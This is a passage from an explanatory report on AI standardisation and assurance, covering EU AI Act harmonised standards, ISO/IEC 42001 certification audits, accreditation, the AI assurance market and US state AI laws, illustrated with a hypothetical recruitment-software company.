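| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
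| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

Two of the standards, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for public enquiry in May. On 21 October the European Parliament's research service still described all the standards except EN 18286 as under development. CEN and CENELEC had been aiming to have them available by the end of the year.

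The part numbers of prEN 18229 have changed, so older guides can mislead. In November 2025 the draft had two parts, the second on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the first part had been split into three, and part 2 covered transparency. The European section of the Luxembourg list has no general draft on accuracy, only one on evaluating computer vision, which doesn't help a company that ranks CVs. The closest match for Larkfield's scoring model is ISO/IEC 4213, an international draft on measuring the performance of models that classify, predict or recommend.

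The draft on bias matters most to Larkfield's applicants. If the committee includes a test method and a limit, assessors can compare Larkfield with its competitor. If the standard only requires providers to evaluate bias and document the result, it will have the same gap as the NIST framework. CMS advises companies to start work now on data governance, risk management, transparency documents and bias testing, so that any later changes should be small.

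Larkfield's supplier falls under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model that Larkfield rents. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points their makers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### When a provider may assess itself

Under the new rules, Larkfield must itself assess whether its software conforms before putting it on the market. For hiring, education and nearly all the other uses in Annex III, Article 43 provides for "internal control", in which the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the product requirements. The provider also confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the sign that a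 product meets EU law.

Some providers need a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. The main case in Annex III is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A provider of such a system may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the product requirements. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. EN 18286 does not meet this condition because it concerns the provider's organisation rather than the product. Unless the Commission cites more standards or adopts common specifications before December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

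AI in a product with its own safety law follows the assessment procedure in that law. If a medical device must be assessed by a notified body, for example, the same assessment has to cover the AI requirements. The European Union's amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies that the assessment must include the provider's quality management system.

Harmonised standards can therefore reduce the amount of outside checking. Once the standards for biometric systems exist, a provider that follows them can declare conformity without an assessment by a notified body. Larkfield needed no outside check even without harmonised standards. The company could misread its own test results, declare conformity and start selling, and the mistake might be discovered only if an authority or a customer asked to see the file.

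### Should private bodies write rules about fundamental rights?

A standard on bias may have to specify how much lower a ranking model can place women than equally qualified men. Engineers can measure the gap, but deciding how much is tolerable is a political judgement. CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, make that judgement when they write the standard, and it has legal effect in 27 countries once the Commission cites the standard.

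Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The group concluded that the committee should work as openly as the expert groups that advise the Commission. It wanted disclosure of the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, the minutes and the working documents.

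The group also argued that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". In response, the Commission cited a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

An outsider cannot tell who is right. The official membership list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The survey results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. The "independent" category is particularly uncertain, because a consultant may be working for a technology company without having to disclose it.

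Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence. At a seminar held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), a presentation for ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does not have the 34 experts it would need to send one to each. It can give a formal opinion on a draft, but the presentation said this right has "limited teeth".

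However, Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group of the committee, and CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps fund this participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, not only on AI.

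The Commission defended the arrangement by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also said that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that Parliament and the member states can object later. In its view, the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that applying the rules for expert groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including the companies that build AI systems.

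The last point is a good argument against banning those companies' experts, but not against requiring them to name their employers, which would not exclude them. The Commission's review is a safeguard, but it is easier to use against a standard that clearly contradicts the Act than against one that resolves an open question in industry's favour. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. If the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, many different limits would meet that requirement.

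If the standard left out the limit, Larkfield's managers would make the political judgement themselves, with even less scrutiny. Legislators could set the most sensitive limits in law, but they would need different figures for hiring, credit and medicine, and would have to update them as the technology changed.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission that its reply had clarified its supervisory role but that important questions about transparency remained. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

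The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed the substance of their standards, and was working to involve civil society more. She still stressed the importance of transparency and suggested how the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

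The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private organisations, so her finding clears the Commission but does not cover how CEN and CENELEC work. Her suggestions are not binding. Unless the rules change, an applicant will have no right to find out which experts argued for any limit in the standard on bias, or who was paying them.

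## How an organisation is audited, certified and accredited

The AI Act lets Larkfield assess its own software, but the bank considering it wants an outsider's view and asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so Larkfield has to hire a certifier. Accredited certifiers follow two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifying any management system, whether for quality, the environment or AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

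### Application and audit days

DTI's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), a form for assessing certifiers in the Philippines, restates the general rules clause by clause. Under these rules, Larkfield's application must list the scope it wants certified, its sites, its staff, any outsourced work that affects conformity, and any consultant who helped build the management system. The certifier then checks that it has people competent to do the audit. If it turns Larkfield down, it has to explain why.

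Next, the certifier calculates how long the audit will take. NSAI starts from the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle, not all employees. It then adjusts the result by percentages for factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises companies to convert part-time AI work into full-time equivalents and to include outside contractors and support teams such as IT and legal.

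Suppose 24 of Larkfield's 60 employees work full-time on the ranking software and 16 others spend a quarter of their time on it, which makes 28 full-time equivalents. If the certifier starts from eight days for 28 people, then adds 15% because hiring is a sensitive use and 10% because Larkfield rents its language model, the audit will take ten auditor days, which two auditors could finish in a week. The ten days do not include the time of a technical expert who accompanies the auditors to explain the models.

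Larkfield supplies the headcount, and leaving people out could make the audit shorter and cheaper. A careful certifier will check the number against an organisation chart.

### Two stages

In stage 1, the auditor finds out whether Larkfield is ready. She reads the scope statement, the risk criteria, the impact assessment and the statement of applicability, and talks to some staff. She also checks that Larkfield is carrying out its internal audits and management reviews. This stage can be fairly informal. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, accepts that an email or a phone call may be enough to agree the stage 1 plan.

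At this point the auditor reports only "areas of concern" that could become nonconformities later. For example, Larkfield's procedure requires a second engineer to review every change to its models, but does not name anyone to review changes by the head of data science. Larkfield can correct this before stage 2.

Stage 2 takes place at Larkfield's offices, where the auditors look for evidence that people follow the procedures. Larkfield agrees the dates in advance, learns the auditors' names in time to object to any of them, and normally provides a guide to accompany each auditor.

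The auditor asks the head of data science what happens before a changed model goes live, and he answers that a second engineer always reviews it. She asks one of the engineers the same question. Then she picks some entries from the change log and asks to see the review for each. If the engineer describes a different procedure, or a review is missing, she has a discrepancy to follow up.

She also examines how Larkfield keeps track of its legal duties, but DTI notes that a certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit". She could be satisfied with Larkfield's process for following equality law without deciding whether the ranking is lawful.

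### What a sample of 20 can miss

Larkfield's log contains 400 changes from the past year, and the auditor has time to check 20. Suppose 5% of the changes, or 20 of the 400, went live without a review. If she picks at random, the probability that her first pick has a review is 380/400. The probability that the second has one too is 379/399, and so on, so the probability that she finds nothing wrong is

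(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (361/381) ≈ 0.35.

The auditor has a 35% chance of finding no missing reviews in her sample of 20, a 39% chance of finding exactly one, and a 26% chance of finding two or more. If two equally careful auditors each drew their own sample of 20, there would be a 45% chance that only one of them would report a problem. Better training would not remove this limit on the audit's reliability.

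A clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 55 of the 400 changes (nearly 14%) lacked a review, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. If 5% lacked a review, as in the original example, the auditor would need to check 55 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At fifteen minutes each, that would take almost 14 hours, a large part of a ten-day audit that must also cover the rest of ISO/IEC 42001.

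Auditors can also choose entries by judgement. Three of the 400 changes were switches to a new version of the language model, which could affect every applicant. A random sample of 20 has only a 14% chance of including any of them, so a sensible auditor would ask for those three first and pick the rest at random. She should choose from the complete log herself, because she would learn very little about the other 380 changes from a folder of 20 examples that Larkfield has prepared.

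### Findings, decision and renewal

One missing review would normally be a minor nonconformity. But several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can show a systemic failure and so amount to a major one, according to ERA's *Major nonconformity*, an entry in the railway agency's glossary that reproduces the definition in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The definition doesn't specify how many, so if the auditor found two missing reviews in 20, she might grade them as major, while a colleague might record two minor ones.

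Larkfield must correct a major nonconformity and deal with its cause, and the certifier must verify this before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only needs to accept Larkfield's plan for fixing it.

At the closing meeting, the audit team presents its findings and says whether it will recommend certification. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant it. This person must understand the standard well enough to judge the report, and the certifier may not outsource the decision. The decision-maker can notice that the evidence in the report does not support a conclusion, but will not see the 380 changes that the auditor never opened.

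If the certifier grants the certificate on 1 March 2027, Larkfield's first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months. A second follows the next year, and a renewal audit must take place before the certificate expires in 2030. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts a surveillance audit at one-third of the initial audit time, which would be a little over three days for Larkfield. European Accreditation gives two-thirds of the initial time as the usual figure for renewing quality and environmental management certificates. At that rate, Larkfield's renewal audit would take nearly seven days.

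Surveillance audits are shorter partly because the certifier can spread its checks of the requirements over the three-year cycle. A control that the auditor examined in 2027 may therefore not be checked again until the renewal audit.

Between visits, Larkfield must tell the certifier promptly about anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. DTI's examples include a new owner, the departure of key technical staff, and a major change to the management system, but not a new version of the language model. Larkfield's supplier changed the model four times last year, so it could change several times between two visits.

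### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The general rules already forbid certifiers to act as management-system consultants. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies this rule to AI. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". NABCB, the Indian board that accredits certifiers, includes these conflict-of-interest rules in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026).

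An auditor may still mention an opportunity for improvement if she does not recommend a specific solution. For example, she could point out that Larkfield's career-break test covers only gaps of eighteen months, but she could not tell Larkfield which other gaps to test or which software to buy.

The largest addition concerns competence. The draft requires auditors to know about AI methods and tools, laws on AI, the client's sector and the client's products. The people who review the audit report and make the certification decision need knowledge in the same areas. Staff who handle applications also need some, because they choose the audit team and set the audit time.

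The team must also suit the client's "technical area", which ISO/IEC describe as a field of AI, an application of AI, or a combination of the two. Larkfield's would be language processing for recruitment, so a team that had only audited image recognition in hospitals would not be suitable. No auditor has to know everything, because the team can pool its knowledge and bring in a technical expert. The expert can advise but may not act as an auditor, so an auditor on the team has to understand the advice well enough to turn it into a finding.

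However, the certifier decides how deep an auditor's knowledge of each area must be. One certifier might expect an auditor to be able to read the code of Larkfield's bias test, and another only to understand the engineer's report on it. If the engineer had ranked the altered CVs against the wrong competitors, an auditor who could read the code would notice, but one who could only understand the report could easily miss it. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 lets Larkfield set its own risk criteria.

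ISO/IEC 42006 contains rules for calculating audit time, with nine pages of worked examples. Its final draft requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover.

### Who checks the certifier

Before accrediting a certifier, an accreditation body examines the certifier's procedures and staff records and sends its own assessors to watch auditors at work. An assessor might sit in on Larkfield's stage 2 audit to judge the auditor, not Larkfield.

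Accreditation bodies undergo checks too. *International recognition*, published by IAAC, the cooperation of accreditation bodies in the Americas, explains that a body must first satisfy a regional group like IAAC and then be re-evaluated every four years. Bodies that pass can join an international arrangement whose members recognise one another's accreditations. A bank in New York can therefore rely on a certificate from a certifier accredited by a European member.

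Since 1 January 2026, the Global Accreditation Cooperation has managed this arrangement. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which covered laboratories. According to ANAB's *The Transition to Global ACI*, the old IAF and ILAC marks remain valid during the transition, probably until January 2029.

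ANAB, an American accreditation body, gave the first US accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the auditing firm Schellman, which announced it on 24 September 2024 (Schellman, 2024). A competitor, A-LIGN (2024), announced its own a month later. Both announcements came before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so ANAB cannot have assessed either firm against the finished standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, along with a rule of ANAB's own.

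The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) ran a pilot first. In September 2025, it reported that its assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more had started.

BSI, the certification business of the British Standards Institution, was the first body UKAS accredited to certify AI management systems. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, together with one from the Dutch body RvA, but it is usually dated to January 2026, when UKAS published its notice. *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (BMTA, 2026), a trade association's report of 27 January, wrongly calls it the world's first. Schellman's accreditation came sixteen months before UKAS's notice. The notice also describes BSI's as the first accreditation for AI management systems, although a later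 sentence accurately calls BSI the first to meet the requirements "under the UKAS process".

Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported on 9 March 2026 that ISOQAR was among the first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation. The next day, BSI (2026) announced its third accreditation, from ANAB.

### Certificates, SOC 2 reports and self-declarations

Larkfield has cheaper or quicker ways to reassure the bank than an accredited certificate, and a salesperson might describe any of them as "independent assurance" or "compliance".

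| Document | Who signs it | Who checks the signer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited certificate | A certifier | An accreditation body | The management system, against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Unaccredited certificate | A certifier | Possibly nobody | The same, if the certifier did the work properly |
| SOC 2 report | A licensed accounting firm | Licensing boards and other accountants | Controls on security and related subjects |
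| Self-declaration | Larkfield | Nobody in advance | Whatever Larkfield declares |

An unaccredited certificate may still be sound. A-LIGN issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in September 2024, the month before it announced its accreditation, and its auditors were presumably already competent. But a buyer cannot easily distinguish such a firm from one that sells certificates after an hour's video call. BSI refers to concerns about a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. These concerns are reasonable, though BSI benefits from them because it sells accredited certificates.

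For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the company's controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

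The bank can therefore learn more from a type 2 report than from a certificate. If the accountant found one unreviewed change in a sample of 20, the bank could read about it in the report. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate looks the same with or without such a finding, and the certifier needs Larkfield's consent to show the bank the audit report. However, the SOC 2 criteria do not require an assessment of how a ranking affects applicants. Larkfield could order both the report and the certification from one firm, such as Schellman.

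A self-declaration is Larkfield's own statement that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. It costs almost nothing and may well be true, but to check it, the bank would have to ask for the evidence and judge it for itself.

### How to read a certificate

Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, write from experience as auditors at Schellman that a certificate's scope covers the company's role, the purpose of its AI, and the names of the AI systems and components included. Under the general rules, the certificate must also give the sites, the standard and its version, the dates, the certifier and an identification code. Larkfield's might contain the following:

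| Item | Larkfield's certificate | What the bank should check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Design, training, testing, supply and support of applicant-ranking software, including the rented language model and the scoring model | Does it name the product the bank is buying, and both of its models? |
| Sites | Head office, Dublin | Do the engineers who retrain the model work there? |
| Role | Developer and provider | Does the role match what Larkfield does for the bank? |
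| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Is this the current version? |
| Statement of applicability | Version 3, 12 January 2027 | Will Larkfield show this version to the bank? |
| Dates | Granted 1 March 2027, expires 28 February 2030 | Has the certificate expired? |
| Certifier and marks | Certifier's name, accreditation body's mark, certificate number | Does the accreditation cover ISO/IEC 42001? |

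The role stated on a certificate is easy to overlook. If a competitor's certificate gives its role only as "user", the competitor may manage the chatbots its staff use in the office very well, but the certificate does not cover how it develops the ranking software it sells.

The bank also needs to check what the accreditation mark covers, because accreditation applies to particular standards. A certifier might be accredited for information security but not yet for AI. The bank can look this up in the accreditation body's public records. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI, for instance, is 34 pages long and had reached its 191st issue by April 2026.

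Finally, the bank should contact the certifier, because the PDF on Larkfield's website may look the same even if the certifier suspended Larkfield's certification last month. The certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers.

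## Who buys and sells AI assurance

Larkfield might deal with five kinds of seller before the bank signs a contract. The first is a certifier such as BSI or DNV, which audits the management system and issues the certificate. Some certifiers also test products; BSI has a service that examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

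Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports and give advice, and some also certify. KPMG's Swiss firm has a brochure titled *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Accounting firms also buy certification. EY (2026) has published its Italian firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whose scope includes auditing and consulting.

Specialist auditors such as Eticas work only on AI. One might examine a year of Larkfield's rankings and report on how men and women scored.

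A testing laboratory measures how a product performs under stated conditions and reports the numbers. UK police asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the accuracy and bias of their live facial recognition. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack et al., 2026) reports that NPL subcontracted a private company.

The fifth kind of seller rents out compliance-automation software, which gathers evidence from a client's other systems and supplies policy templates. At Larkfield, it could copy the change log every night and flag any unreviewed change, but it could not show whether a reviewer had read the code.

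Two documents called AI audits may have little in common. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cites a study by UK regulators on how audits differ between providers. Larger UK providers tend to audit a system's whole life cycle and make recommendations specific to the client, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off audits of governance.

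### How big is the market?

The best figures are for the UK. DSIT reports that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance there in 2024. They employed about 12,572 people and produced an estimated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on goods and services from other firms. The consultancy Frontier Economics made the estimates, which are rough. For example, DSIT puts London's share of the suppliers at between 47% and 69%.

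The 524 firms are mostly AI developers (225) and diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services (182), rather than independent auditors. Another 33 are "in-house adopters", and the remaining 84 are specialists. Most of the specialists are very small, but together they account for more than a third of the value added. The UK government also estimates that only 161 assurance firms are UK-based, so most of the 524 presumably have their headquarters abroad.

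DSIT suggests that developers dominate because they can see how a model was made and outsiders often cannot. If the company that rents Larkfield its language model also sold a tool for testing the model's output, a count like this could include it. Even an excellent tool would not give the bank an outside opinion. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make.

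The number of firms counted depends heavily on the definition. An earlier government study found 17 specialist firms in 2023, and DSIT treats the rise to 84 as growth. Some of it probably is, but the two numbers come from different studies, which may have defined specialist firms differently. A narrower study, the UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, counted only firms that protect AI systems from attack. It found 66, of which 14 did nothing else.

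Global estimates are further apart. Dialectica's *The Market for AI Governance and ISO 42001 Adoption* values the world market for "AI governance" at $197.9 million in 2024, less than a fifth of the UK's assurance figure for the same year, and projects $6.63 billion by 2034. Karner and colleagues cite a model that puts the world market for "AI assurance technologies" at $276 billion by 2030, more than forty times as much and four years sooner. The two forecasts cannot be measuring the same thing, and neither is a good basis for a business plan.

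There are two official projections of the UK market's size in 2035. The lower one, £6.53 billion, assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says this could happen even if many of today's barriers persist. The higher one, £18.8 billion, appears in the roadmap and depends on removing barriers to AI adoption. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow about 18% a year for eleven years to reach the lower figure and about 30% a year to reach the higher one, which is better read as an ambition.

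### How many companies hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate?

Nobody has a reliable total for certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. The usual source for certificate numbers is the ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates from accredited certifiers. Global STD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), covers 16 standards but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. It gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

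Other totals conflict. Explore Agentic, a website about AI agents, says the worldwide count had passed 100 by late January 2026. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, puts it at "fewer than 500" in early 2026. The training company NovelVista gives a figure of about 350 by mid-2026, citing "industry compilations", but warns that ISO keeps no consolidated count. None of these is strong evidence.

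A certifier's count of its own certificates is more reliable. In a presentation on 23 June 2026, Conte and Savini (2026) reported that DNV had issued 46 worldwide, six of them in Italy. Their slides wrongly list the certificate of the IT company Cognizant, dated 16 December 2024, as the world's first. A-LIGN had issued one that September, and AWS announced its own in November.

The total is probably in the hundreds. Even 500 would be only about 0.5 per cent of the number for ISO/IEC 27001. The accreditation bodies' global register, IAF CertSearch (2025), now has daily statistics and could eventually provide a better count, but only of accredited certificates. Any count also has to separate certificates from sites. Mesopartner, a consultancy, notes that certifiers used to confuse the two in the ISO Survey, and that some important certifiers did not respond in some years. A fall in a country's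 figures may therefore mean only that one large certifier did not respond.

### Why companies buy assurance

Larkfield is buying a certificate because a customer asked for one. Explore Agentic says that questions about ISO/IEC 42001 are standard in tenders in regulated industries and in European procurement. The trade association techUK, whose members include both buyers and sellers of assurance, points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that most organisations buy their AI instead of building it. This gives their purchasing departments a lot of influence over suppliers. techUK adds that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before investing, and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover (as with AIUC-1).

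Governments are also large customers. DSIT has developed a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, which draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework, and it wants to build the tool into government purchasing. In defence and policing, Karner and colleagues found that organisations turn to outside testers because they lack skilled staff, want an independent result or hope to pay less. Secrecy prevents police forces from describing their needs to the whole market, so they tend to go back to the same few vetted companies.

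Most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation, according to DSIT's economic analysis. These customers need a mark that other people recognise, and may care less about what the auditor finds. The report's survey of 1,347 business leaders is broadly consistent with this. Nearly all of them had heard of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), but fewer knew of the two services most likely to find faults in Larkfield's product: bias audits (62%) and red teaming (35%), in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

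Laws also create demand for assurance, even outside the places where they apply. UK customers increasingly consider the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits when they look for a provider. Some US states have tried the gentler method of giving companies legal credit for following a framework.

### Legal credit in the US states

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care. They could have shown this by running a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 14 May 2026, before the Act took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which withdrew that option. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted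 Implications for Health Care* (2026).

The replacement drops the mandatory programmes aligned to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to the legal news site LawFuel. It also removes the defence for companies that followed a framework. Instead, companies get 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) describes a federal court order from April that may delay enforcement. The order, in a case brought by the AI company xAI, also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The attorney general must first finish writing the rules. xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and enforcement cannot begin until 14 days after the court's decision on that request.

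Texas still gives companies credit for following a risk management framework, but less than some lawyers say. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a court may not find a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through feedback from someone else, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only a company relying on an internal review must also "substantially" comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* treats compliance with the NIST framework as a defence on its own. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* ties the defence to violations that the company itself discovers, which fits the law's wording better.

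Suppose a Larkfield salesman persuades an engineer to mark down everyone over fifty for a customer in Dallas. If an engineer discovers this in a test, Larkfield has a defence whether or not it has followed any framework. If an internal review discovers it, Larkfield has that defence only if it has substantially complied with the framework. A court will then have to decide what substantial compliance means, because the framework has no requirements.

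The Texas law would not help the women with career breaks. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate, and a worse result for one group does not by itself prove intent.

Connecticut's approach is more useful for a hiring product. The legislature passed SB 5 on 1 May 2026, and by June S&P Global was describing it as law. In a discrimination case about hiring software, courts will consider whether the company tested for bias, so Larkfield's career-break test would count in its favour and having no test would count against it. Kelley Drye also describes a voluntary scheme in which companies submit to an approved programme, possibly run by a third party, and the state then treats them as complying with its data privacy and consumer protection laws. The scheme does not cover discrimination.

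Three other states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Larkfield is not a frontier developer, though its supplier may be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, creates direct demand for auditors. It will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which will give auditors few but very large clients. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar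 on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

### When buyers cannot judge an audit

Most buyers of assurance cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one, because both produce similar-looking documents. Price competition then favours the careless auditor, who has lower costs. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

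Suppose the bank pays for its own audit of Larkfield. A careful audit costs the auditor €15,000 and is worth €20,000 to the bank. A quick one costs €5,000 and is worth €7,000. The bank believes that half of all auditors are careful but cannot tell which, so it will pay at most the average value, €13,500. A careful auditor would lose €1,500 at that price, so the careful ones leave the market or switch to quick audits. Once the bank realises that only quick audits are left, it will pay at most €7,000. It would have paid €16,000 for a careful audit if it could have recognised one.

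The pressure is stronger when Larkfield pays. If the bank accepts either certificate, Larkfield has a reason to choose the cheaper audit even when it knows which is better.

It is hard to say how far cheap audits are driving out careful ones in AI assurance. Frontier Economics lists unequal information as one of the market's four main barriers, but bases this on economic theory and the characteristics of the market, not on a comparison of audits. DSIT says the quality of the tools and services on sale is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics that could result in harm. That is worrying, but a researcher would need prices and a record of what each auditor had missed to show that careful audits are being driven out.

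Auditors' concern for their reputation helps counteract this problem. DNV has dozens of ISO/IEC 42001 clients and many more for other standards, and it could lose them in a scandal over one certificate. But a bad certificate harms an auditor's reputation only if people find out about it. People ask who inspected a bridge after it collapses, but when Larkfield's software ranks a qualified nurse 150th, she assumes that other applicants were better, and nobody looks for the auditor. Reputation should therefore be a stronger incentive in security audits, where a break-in is sometimes hard to hide, than in fairness audits.

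Accreditation sets a minimum standard of quality. An accredited certifier must follow the rules on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006, so it cannot win Larkfield's business by offering to do a ten-day audit in three. BSI advertises its accreditation as a way to stand out in a market that is "becoming crowded", which suggests that certifiers expect customers to pay attention to it. But companies that sell bias audits or compliance software have no equivalent of ISO/IEC 42006 to follow, and certifiers that exceed the minimum can still compete on price.

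Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when customers cannot judge the work. If the bank lost €2 million because of a fault that any competent auditor would have found, it might try to recover the money from the auditor. It would have to show that the auditor was careless and that this caused the loss, which is difficult when the audit covered a management system and the fault was in a model. The applicants would find it even harder to recover their losses, since they have no contract with the auditor.

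A buyer with some expertise can do without much of this. The bank could send Larkfield 50 CVs with known contents and count the errors in the tables, which would take an employee a day or two. If the result was far worse than in the auditor's report, the bank would have reason to doubt both Larkfield and the auditor.

### The UK's plan to improve quality

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap addresses the difficulty of judging the quality of AI assurance more directly than most official documents. It identifies four barriers to a good market in third-party assurance, including two that affect quality and skills. Customers cannot tell how good a service is, partly because the technical standards are unfinished, and too few people combine knowledge of machine learning, law and governance.

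The third barrier is access to information. Companies are reluctant to show an auditor their training data or models, partly because of commercial secrecy. Even if Larkfield is willing to show everything it has, the inner workings of the language model belong to its supplier. The fourth barrier is the need for new testing methods that keep up with AI. There are few places where developers and auditors can work on them together. The government set aside £11 million for new methods.

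It considered three ways to improve quality.

| Option | What Larkfield could find out | The government's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Whether the individual auditor is qualified | Depends on training courses and an agreed list of skills, which are still missing |
| Certification of processes | Whether the auditor's method, for a bias audit for example, meets a standard | Slow and expensive, and the methods are still changing |
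| Accreditation of firms | Whether the firm is competent and impartial | Firms offer very different services, and few standards exist to assess them against |

The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two options. A certificate for a method of bias testing might suggest that experts agree on the method when they do not, and would make it harder for the firm to change the method later. The cost of certification could also keep small firms out. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average.

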